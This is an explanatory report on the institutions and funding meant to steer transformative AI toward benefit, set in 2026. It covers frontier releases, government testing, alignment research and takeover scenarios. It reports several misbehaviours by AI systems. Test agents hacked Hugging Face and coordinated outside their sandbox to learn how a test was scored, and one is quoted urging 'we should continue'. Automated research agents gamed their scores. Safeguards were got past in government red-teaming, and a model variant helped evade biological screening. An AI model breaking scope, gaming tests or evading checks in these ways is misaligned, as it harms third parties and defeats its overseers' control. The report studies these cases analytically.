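# Institutions and Funding for Steering Transformative AI Toward Benefit

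## What steering AI toward benefit means, and who does it now

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of rules, organisations and decisions through which people control how AI is built and used. Some people argue that the most advanced systems will benefit the public broadly only if governments, companies and donors set up laws, public bodies, company structures and funding early. Others expect technical progress to produce most of the benefit, and think that early rules would mainly hinder it.

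The dispute is recent. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) dates the first calls for AI regulation to soon after 2012, when Geoff Hinton and his students at the University of Toronto showed that a deep neural network (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) could outperform other approaches to recognising images. For the next decade, she writes, lawmakers focused on particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions, hiring and self-driving cars. That approach became harder to sustain after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A single model could now serve an almost unlimited range of purposes, so lawmakers had to ask whether to regulate the model itself. By mid-2025, legislators in US states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills.

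### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used nearly the same wording to decide which projects to fund. The definition is based on a system's effects rather than its abilities, so a model that outscored every human expert on an exam would not qualify if it changed little in society. This means that no test score can show that transformative AI has arrived, and people who plan for it are acting on a forecast. Open Philanthropy forecast only that such a change was possible in the coming decades, and considered it unclear whether it would go well or poorly.

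A *frontier developer* is a company that builds *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The three largest frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

*Alignment* means making an AI system act as specified people or principles intend. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, contrasts this technical task with a broader "sociotechnical" alignment, which would bring the system, the organisation running it and the surrounding law into line with collective welfare. In this report, the word has its technical sense unless otherwise stated.

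An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that make and apply them. Examples include statutes, courts, agencies, company charters and foundations, but not a chief executive's promise or a single government order. Hadfield's term "legal infrastructure" largely overlaps with this definition, but it refers to the machinery for making and enforcing rules, as distinct from the rules themselves.

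*Steering* means changing which systems developers build, how fast they build them, under what conditions, and who gains from them. It need not involve a government. In autumn 2026 OpenAI held back one model, briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those decisions affected what the company built, how fast and under what conditions, but who gains depends mostly on prices, ownership, taxes and gifts.

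### Three senses of "benefit"

People who say AI should benefit humanity may mean any of three things. They may mean *avoiding catastrophe*, which means lowering the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster. They may mean *raising total welfare* through more health, knowledge and wealth overall, whoever receives them. Or they may mean *sharing the gains widely*, so that people who do not own AI companies also end up better off.

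Funders and officials often combine different meanings of benefit. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes hopes for faster science, better health and "unprecedented prosperity", and fears that misuse, loss of control or drastic social change could endanger civilisation. It covers catastrophe and total welfare, but not who gets the prosperity. Wa Nkongolo emphasises solidarity and justice, and asks whether AI systems entrench existing disadvantage. Some philosophers and economists go further, arguing from separate premises that the public has a moral claim to a share of the gains.

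The three senses can conflict in a single decision. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it as open only to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification and to some enterprise customers. The restriction probably lowers the risk of a catastrophe, since fewer people can misuse the model. It also sacrifices some welfare, because an unverified researcher with a good idea has to use the more restricted version, and it gives the less restricted version to organisations that are already established.

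For institutions, too, reducing AI's risks is different from increasing or sharing its benefits. Proving that a licensing scheme would make disasters rarer does not prove that it would make anyone richer, and a tax on AI profits could spread the gains without making any system safer.

### Who decides today

A few private companies decide what to build and when to sell it. Hadfield sets out why outsiders find those decisions hard to check. Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements shield the work. Academic researchers cannot reproduce the largest models, whereas a safety regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart. Hadfield argues that governments and the public know little about frontier models beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose.

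Governments can test an AI product themselves once it is on sale. In spring 2026 investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours and put together attack plans that GAO judged largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. This kind of covert testing works only on products the public can use, not on models still inside a laboratory.

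Investors have less direct power, since they supply the money for building models but do not approve them. Bloomberg reported that in mid-November 2026 OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut. A company in that position has reason both to release new products quickly and to avoid a public accident, and outsiders can rarely tell which mattered more in a given decision.

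Governments have powers over parts of the process. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both rely on documentation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain, for both, how it manages the gravest risks. China has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots. The US federal government has a testing centre, which, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), has no permanent head and no longer publishes research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

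### One release, step by step

OpenAI released a frontier model called GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Before that date, several groups had a say in different ways.

The process begins inside the company. OpenAI divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment (its own employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, and top management can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair, as announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

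This internal process can lead a company to hold back a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the previous version, because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization", a phrase Bloomberg quotes.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its most consequential finding was that, in an early variant with one layer of protection switched off, the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. SecureBio's testing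 led to a change in the model, but the testers had no power to stop the release. As the Associated Press notes, the companies can limit such evaluators' access or do without them.

The federal government's formal role is also advisory. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. On paper, the government could comment on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra but could not use the order to forbid it.

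On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. The department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

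In the same month, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to press reports cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). AFP reported that the public launch followed in July (*OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026).

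The US government can stop an AI deployment, but in June 2026 it did so with a tool designed for something else. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account of the evidence deserves some caution. Yet it did not object to a government veto as such. In place of an order, it asked for what this report would call an institution, a statutory power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

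These outside checks mostly happen around a model's public release, but companies can use a model before then. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.2 Astra before customers could. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have told reporters that some of their newest models may never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Checks tied to public release don't cover models that are never released, and Anthropic has said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

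### How fast the systems are changing

Every argument about when to build institutions depends on the speed of AI progress. Three recent measurements give some idea of it.

- **Releases.** Between 9 and 18 November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all brought out new flagship models, by TecAdmin's count. Fable 5.2 appeared about five months after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5.
- **Performance and price.** Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, against 62.3% for its Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also costs 20% less to use than Fable 5.1. The scores are the company's own.
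- **AI that helps to build AI.** OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it has released to customers. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this from the company's safety documentation.

The count of releases is the weakest of these, since companies time their launches in response to competitors. The self-improvement rating matters most for questions of timing, because if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, progress may speed up and past rates would understate future ones. However, the rating is a company's judgement of its own product, and it shows only whether a threshold has been crossed, not how fast progress is.

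Unreleased models may be further ahead. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of a research version of Claude. Exame also reports that the communities behind the proof-checking tools Lean and Mathlib said they had verified it. Zvi had not yet examined the proof and called it "claimed".

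Safety measurements may not have kept up. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's results alone do not establish this.

Public bodies work more slowly than AI companies. GAO ran its covert tests in spring and published its findings on 18 November. In the ten days before publication, three of the four companies concerned had released new flagship models. Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for technology's tendency to develop faster than the law that governs it.

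### The range of positions

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what to do. Most of the positions fall near one of four points.

| Position | What it asks for now | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress suffices | Research without new regulation | Yann LeCun, AI researcher |
| Markets and existing law suffice | Voluntary cooperation, enforcement of current criminal law, no licensing | The Trump administration, in its order of June 2026 |
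| Build capacity now, restrict later | Compulsory disclosure to government, with limits to follow if the evidence supports them | Gillian Hadfield, legal scholar |
| Restrict now | A limit on advancing the most powerful systems until reliable means of control exist | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI |

LeCun fits his place in the table only approximately. Hadfield reports that he is sure fears of existential risk are ridiculous and regulation would needlessly throttle innovation, but not that he thinks engineering will settle every social question. Wa Nkongolo describes the purer assumption, that a system is safe if it does what its operator tells it to do, as a traditional way of thinking about AI safety, without attributing it to anyone by name. Credentials do not show who is right, because LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton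 and Yoshua Bengio, who both want governments to act immediately against what they regard as a threat to humanity's existence.

The Trump administration's order directs the Attorney General to use existing statutes against people who commit crimes with AI, and leaves developers free to release what they like. But the Commerce Department took action against Anthropic within two weeks of the order, which makes the administration's position less clear.

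Hadfield rejects the premise that AI is a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can handle. She would begin by requiring developers to tell the government, in confidence, what they are building and what they know about its risks, but would not require them to meet any safety standard. *Capacity-building* in this sense means giving public bodies the staff, information and legal powers to act later. Open Philanthropy used the same term for training courses, events and career support for people who might work on AI risks. Hadfield's version also overlaps with restriction more than the table suggests, because she would let the government suspend a model's registration, and so halt its use, if a serious danger were discovered.

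Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made his call on 22 November 2026, five days after the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Exame notes that the call does not commit OpenAI or anyone else to stop. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly, and unlike Pachocki, she will have a formal part in writing it.

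## Would technically aligned AI be enough?

People who expect technical progress to do most of the work need not believe that AI is harmless. At its strongest, their view grants that a badly built system could do great damage, and treats preventing that damage as an engineering problem. It has three premises:

1. Developers can make an AI system reliably pursue a target that someone has specified.
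2. Developers who can do this will do it.
3. Systems aligned in this way produce good outcomes for society.

If all three premises are true, new laws and oversight bodies have little left to fix, and the money and talent they absorb would do more good in research. But someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 51% sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A false premise would reveal a gap, but it wouldn't show that an institution could fill it.

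Some people who would halt AI development share part of this picture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, wants development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved" (quoted in Großmann, 2026). In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence objects that this treats alignment as something researchers can solve once, after which development can safely resume.

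### Measurement before rules

Advocates of technical work also argue that research has to come before legislation, because no institution can enforce what nobody can measure. A regulator that requires AI systems to be honest needs a way to tell an honest system from a dishonest one. Without it, inspectors cannot find violations and courts cannot rule on them. Economists call a related difficulty non-verifiability. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains that even when the people involved can observe what an agent did, a court or regulator may be unable to verify it. Advocates conclude that a law passed before the research is done would either go unenforced or enforce a poor substitute for what lawmakers wanted.

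The argument counts against rules that set a standard of alignment, but not against rules about simpler things, such as whether a developer filed a document or let an inspector in. The confidential disclosure that Hadfield proposes, for example, requires no test of alignment. Measuring alignment also depends on access to the models, which trade secrecy can block, so a rule may sometimes have to come before the research.

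### Can developers make a system pursue a specified target?

Some of the strongest recent evidence that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether such agents could mitigate ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

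For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and from using test data. A separate check disqualified methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

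The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For a single benchmark, or standard test, it is

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.64 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.04 on another, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is only 0.16. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by doing very well on one test.

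For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they also reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations where an auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks and gave them up to eight hours to develop an idea. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

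Another of their experiments is closer to the situation developers will face, where the system being aligned is more capable than the one helping them. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. In this experiment, though, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

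The team acknowledges that its results cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents cannot work on a new or rare failure that has no benchmark. When the team gave them a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so even a known failure needs several good tests. The team also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

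The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, confirmed these cases, and the count excludes any cheating the monitoring missed. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which made the models the agents used, although the team has published its code and benchmarks.

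*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong with research that is harder to check. Much of alignment research involves loosely defined tasks on which people struggle to tell good work from bad. Even if no AI agent sabotaged the work, an automated research programme could produce a convincing assessment with a serious error that neither people nor other AI agents notice. The developer would then be confident in a misaligned system. The Anthropic experiments can't rule this out, because fixed tests decided their results. Any plan to leave the hardest problems to later AI systems would have to address this risk.

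Großmann makes a more general argument from the difficulty of verification, which here means proving that a system has some property on every possible input. He cites results showing that this is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks, meaning no known method solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the networks grow. For designs powerful enough to run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, meaning no method gives the right answer in every instance. A finite number of tests can't provide a general guarantee either if the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

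These worst-case results show that every checking method fails, or takes too long, on some system, but not that any particular system defeats every method. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, but a program that counts to ten and quits clearly stops. School timetabling is NP-hard in general, yet schools still produce timetables. Developers choose what to build, so they can favour designs that are easier to check. Großmann accepts that the results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

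A developer might also settle for something short of proof. If it runs 3,000 independent trials under the conditions in which people will use the system and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Großmann answers that even a low rate may be too high at scale. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. That would be a nuisance if the failures were rude answers, but even one could be a disaster if it helped someone make a pathogen.

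This kind of testing is less reassuring when people are actively looking for inputs that make safeguards fail, because they make rare failures common. It is also less reassuring if models behave better when they recognise a test, which is why Zvi was wary of GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores. Developers look increasingly able to correct known, measurable failures, but neither the experiments nor the theorems establish whether they can correct failures that nobody has thought to test for.

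### Will developers who can align their systems do so?

A developer may know how to make a system safe and still have a reason to skimp on safety work. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth 100 units (the figures are invented). Each can finish its safety work or skimp on it to move faster. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. A developer that skimps while its rival is careful has a 90% chance. Each developer that skimps also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the market for both.

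| Expected gain | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A skimps** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

If only A skimps, the market has an 80% chance of surviving, so A can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 and B can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. If both skimp, the chance falls to 60%, and each can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30.

A gains 22 by skimping whatever B does, because it gets 72 instead of 50 if B doesn't skimp and 30 instead of 8 if B does. B is in the same position. So both skimp and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or misjudges the risk.

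Small changes to the numbers show what could get the developers out of it:

- **A penalty.** A fine of more than 22 for skimping would make care the better choice. If inspectors caught only one skimper in four, the fine would have to exceed 88, and if they caught nobody, no fine would be large enough. So the argument about measurement applies here too.
- **Cheaper safety.** If skimping alone raised the chance of winning only to 60%, the skimper would expect 48 and its careful rival 32. Each developer would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did. The tipping point is 62.5%. Technical work that makes safety faster can therefore solve the problem without any regulator.
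- **Fear of disaster.** If a disaster would cost each developer more than 110 on top of the lost market, both would take care.

The game leaves out factors that could make the real situation better or worse. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the other is doing may learn to cooperate, although this is less likely if one early win settles the contest. The table also omits the public, who would suffer in a disaster but have no say in the choice. The result depends heavily on how much time a frontier developer would save by skimping, which nobody outside the companies knows.

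One real accident gives limited evidence about these incentives. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack while taking part in a test of hacking skills.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Großmann quotes one agent's output, which called the break-in "outside intended scope" and then added,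 "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

The incident is mainly evidence about control, since the agents pursued a test score by means their developer had not intended. It is weaker evidence about what drives developers. The attack hit another company, and a developer has less reason to prevent accidents when others suffer some of the harm. But careful developers have accidents too, so the incident does not show that OpenAI skimped on safety to beat a rival. To determine whether it did, an investigator would need to know which precautions OpenAI had considered and rejected for the sake of speed. OpenAI's later decision to pause some of its training is slight evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which a developer never slows down on its own.

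### Would aligned systems add up to a good society?

Großmann argues that society could still go wrong even if every AI system did what the people it works for intended, because aligning each system does not align society as a whole. A resident who asks an AI assistant to write an objection to a building project gets what she wanted. But if a million residents do the same, the planning office can no longer read the objections. Many public bodies rely on the time it takes to write to them to limit how many submissions they receive, and AI removes that limit.

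Other harms come from feedback loops. Großmann describes a model that assigns police to areas. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the model sends even more officers there. This can happen even if every record is accurate.

Großmann also cites an experiment with agents built from models trained on Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for its models. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse on ethical criteria. Because no experiment of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, as Großmann admits, the experiments illustrate his claim but don't prove it.

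It would be hard for even a truly aligned system to foresee these effects and hold back, as a defender of technical work might expect it to. It would have to predict what millions of other systems were about to do, and then refuse requests that are harmless on their own, which its users might reasonably call misalignment.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to whole economies and governments. They argue that these serve ordinary people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who are able to refuse an order. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%.

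If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less and have less incentive to look after them. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose out to a competitor that lets AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. Each handover may make sense for whoever makes it, and the AI systems may follow their instructions throughout.

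Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their influence over where the economy and the state are going. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, may only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens. This is a problem for advocates of institutions as well as their opponents, because the state itself could drift away from serving its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

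There are several reasons to doubt this scenario. The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly every role, yet Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the US labour share has been remarkably stable for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A gradual process also gives people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from replacing people will spend some of their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

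The oil comparison also has a counterexample in Norway, which was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A single country proves little, but the example fits the claim that institutions hold up better if they are in place before the money arrives.

### Can a fair process supply the target?

Whether aligned systems benefit society also depends on what they are aligned with. LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still favour one group at the expense of others. Since people disagree about values, developers have no agreed set of correct ones to use.

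*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that two common alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are too incomplete to guide systems that many people use in many settings. It adds that both neglect the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. The paper proposes aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process instead. People who disagree about values might still accept the result of a process they consider fair.

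Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested one such procedure in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Some participants chose principles for an AI system without knowing what position they would occupy, a device the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. They chose principles that put the worst-off first more often than participants who knew their position, and more often endorsed those principles on reflection. The team attributes the difference to greater concern for fairness rather than to participants' politics or attitudes to risk.

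Großmann finds this approach more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. There is also a practical difficulty, because a research team can run a process once but its result binds nobody. Making the result a target for real systems requires an institution, with lasting rules and a body to apply them. The institution has to decide who takes part, which developers must follow the result and when to repeat the process. It also has to settle cases that the principles did not foresee, as courts do with incomplete contracts.

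So the reply does seem to assume one, though not necessarily a public one. A company could run the process under its own charter. But it would then choose the participants and could drop the result if following it became expensive, so outsiders would have a reason to doubt that the process was fair. Even a process that everyone accepted would not solve Großmann's other problem, because a million requests that each comply with fair principles can still overwhelm a planning office.

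*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favors an institutional approach, recommending less focus on involving people in training AI and more on making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. It draws on the example of public health officials and car designers, who make morally contested decisions without being elected. It argues that people usually have good reason to accept those decisions because democratic bodies oversee them indirectly and the decision-makers can give reasons that others can challenge. Both conditions depend on agencies and regulations that already exist.

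## Which problems can be left for more capable AI to solve?

People take years to design agencies and regulations, and more capable AI might design better ones in less time. This suggests aligning advanced AI first, then using it to work out which laws and institutions society needs. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse set out this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), mainly to limit its scope. In their version, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is badly misaligned, it will take control and human laws will stop mattering. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can today. The argument concludes that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now.

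Some safety researchers treat a version of this as a working plan. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes handing AI systems nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The handover would happen as soon as the systems were capable enough, but only if they were not secretly working against people.

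Other people accept the first half of the argument and want to stop building superintelligence altogether. In a forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, one critic puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and complains that the paper assumes alignment is possible. Moorhouse replies by comparing someone who puts the chance at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. The first person should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as the second does. Other preparation is useful only if there is no takeover, so the first person should consider it about 0.4 times as important (40 ÷ 99), which is still enough to justify doing some. At the critic's 90%, the figure falls to about 0.1. The critic also argues that if the only way to prevent a takeover is not to build superintelligence, then preventing it would also remove most of the problems that the other preparation is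 meant to address.

### When waiting makes sense

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many tasks should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, chemists who look for candidates by hand today will help only the patients treated before the new tools arrive.

The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose experts need two years to write a technical code, and an AI system available in three years could write it in a month. If the experts start now, society gets the code 13 months sooner than if it waits for the system. If the system arrives in 18 months instead, it will finish before the experts do, and their work will have brought no benefit unless the system learns from it.

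AI help should also be cheaper later. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of words) in under three years. A regulator with a fixed budget could buy far more analysis by waiting.

Drug discovery also shows the limits of waiting for more capable AI. AI may find promising molecules quickly, but clinical trials still take time. Similarly, AI could speed up analysis in public institutions, but elections, negotiations and hiring depend on people.

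Waiting is also less attractive if more capable AI is a long way off. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve explosively. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument, many of the examples given by the best-known proponents of explosive improvement describe rapid improvement without evidence that it will happen. If he is right, deferring a task could mean decades without an institution to do it. But the problems would also arrive more slowly, and society could deal with them by trial and error, as it usually does.

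### Problems that arrive before the help

A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a company or a country. Any superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already hold some power than to take over on its own.

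Großmann's flood of planning objections is a smaller problem of this kind. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the researcher Chris Schmitz says Britain already has an AI tool for making them. He suggests letting each citizen make only one submission. A more capable system might produce a better rule, but planning offices have to deal with the objections in the meantime.

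People can sometimes postpone a problem until more capable AI can help. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, and wait until they have better advice to decide how to share other stars. The agreement would itself be an early institution, but much simpler than a full set of property rules.

### Opportunities that close early

**Precedents.** The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many military drones they build later. A future AI adviser might write a better treaty, but it would have to persuade armies that already owned the weapons to accept it.

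**Time lags.** A US senator elected in November 2026 will hold the seat until January 2033. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, voters would already have chosen some of the people in charge, and its advice, however good, could not make the next election come sooner. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge that advice.

**The veil of ignorance.** Countries competing to build superintelligence don't know who will win until someone does. Their ignorance is real, unlike that of the participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance to share the benefits.

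Suppose, to use invented figures, that the United States has an 80% chance of winning everything and China has a 20% chance. They could agree instead to split the benefits 80–20 whoever wins. Suppose also that each country values a share of the benefits at the square root of that share, so the first fifth is worth more to it than the last fifth.

| | Expected value without a deal | Value of the deal |
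|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| **China** | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both do better by signing. But if the United States then wins, it gets 1 from keeping everything and only 0.89 from honouring the deal.

The result depends on that square root. A government that valued each extra share of power equally would be indifferent between the gamble and the deal. The winner might also be too strong for anyone to enforce the deal against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. But the incentive to sign disappears when the race ends, and the technology for enforcing the deal may not exist by then.

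### Choices that affect the help itself

Preparation can make AI's help available sooner. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Simpler purchasing rules and secure systems could give those officials access months earlier, which would matter a great deal if AI were advancing quickly.

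Developers also decide what kind of advice a model gives. It could flatter a politician and confirm their mistakes, or be more independent and challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a model should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers need to answer this before a president gives such an order. Politicians already rely on these systems to some extent. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* uses detection software to estimate that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates.

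Who gets to use the most capable systems is a separate choice. Anthropic already limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. If only a few companies or officials could consult such systems, other people would find it harder to hold them to account. Wider access would reduce that danger but could give more people help with weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse would therefore widen access but withhold certain kinds of dangerous knowledge.

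MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

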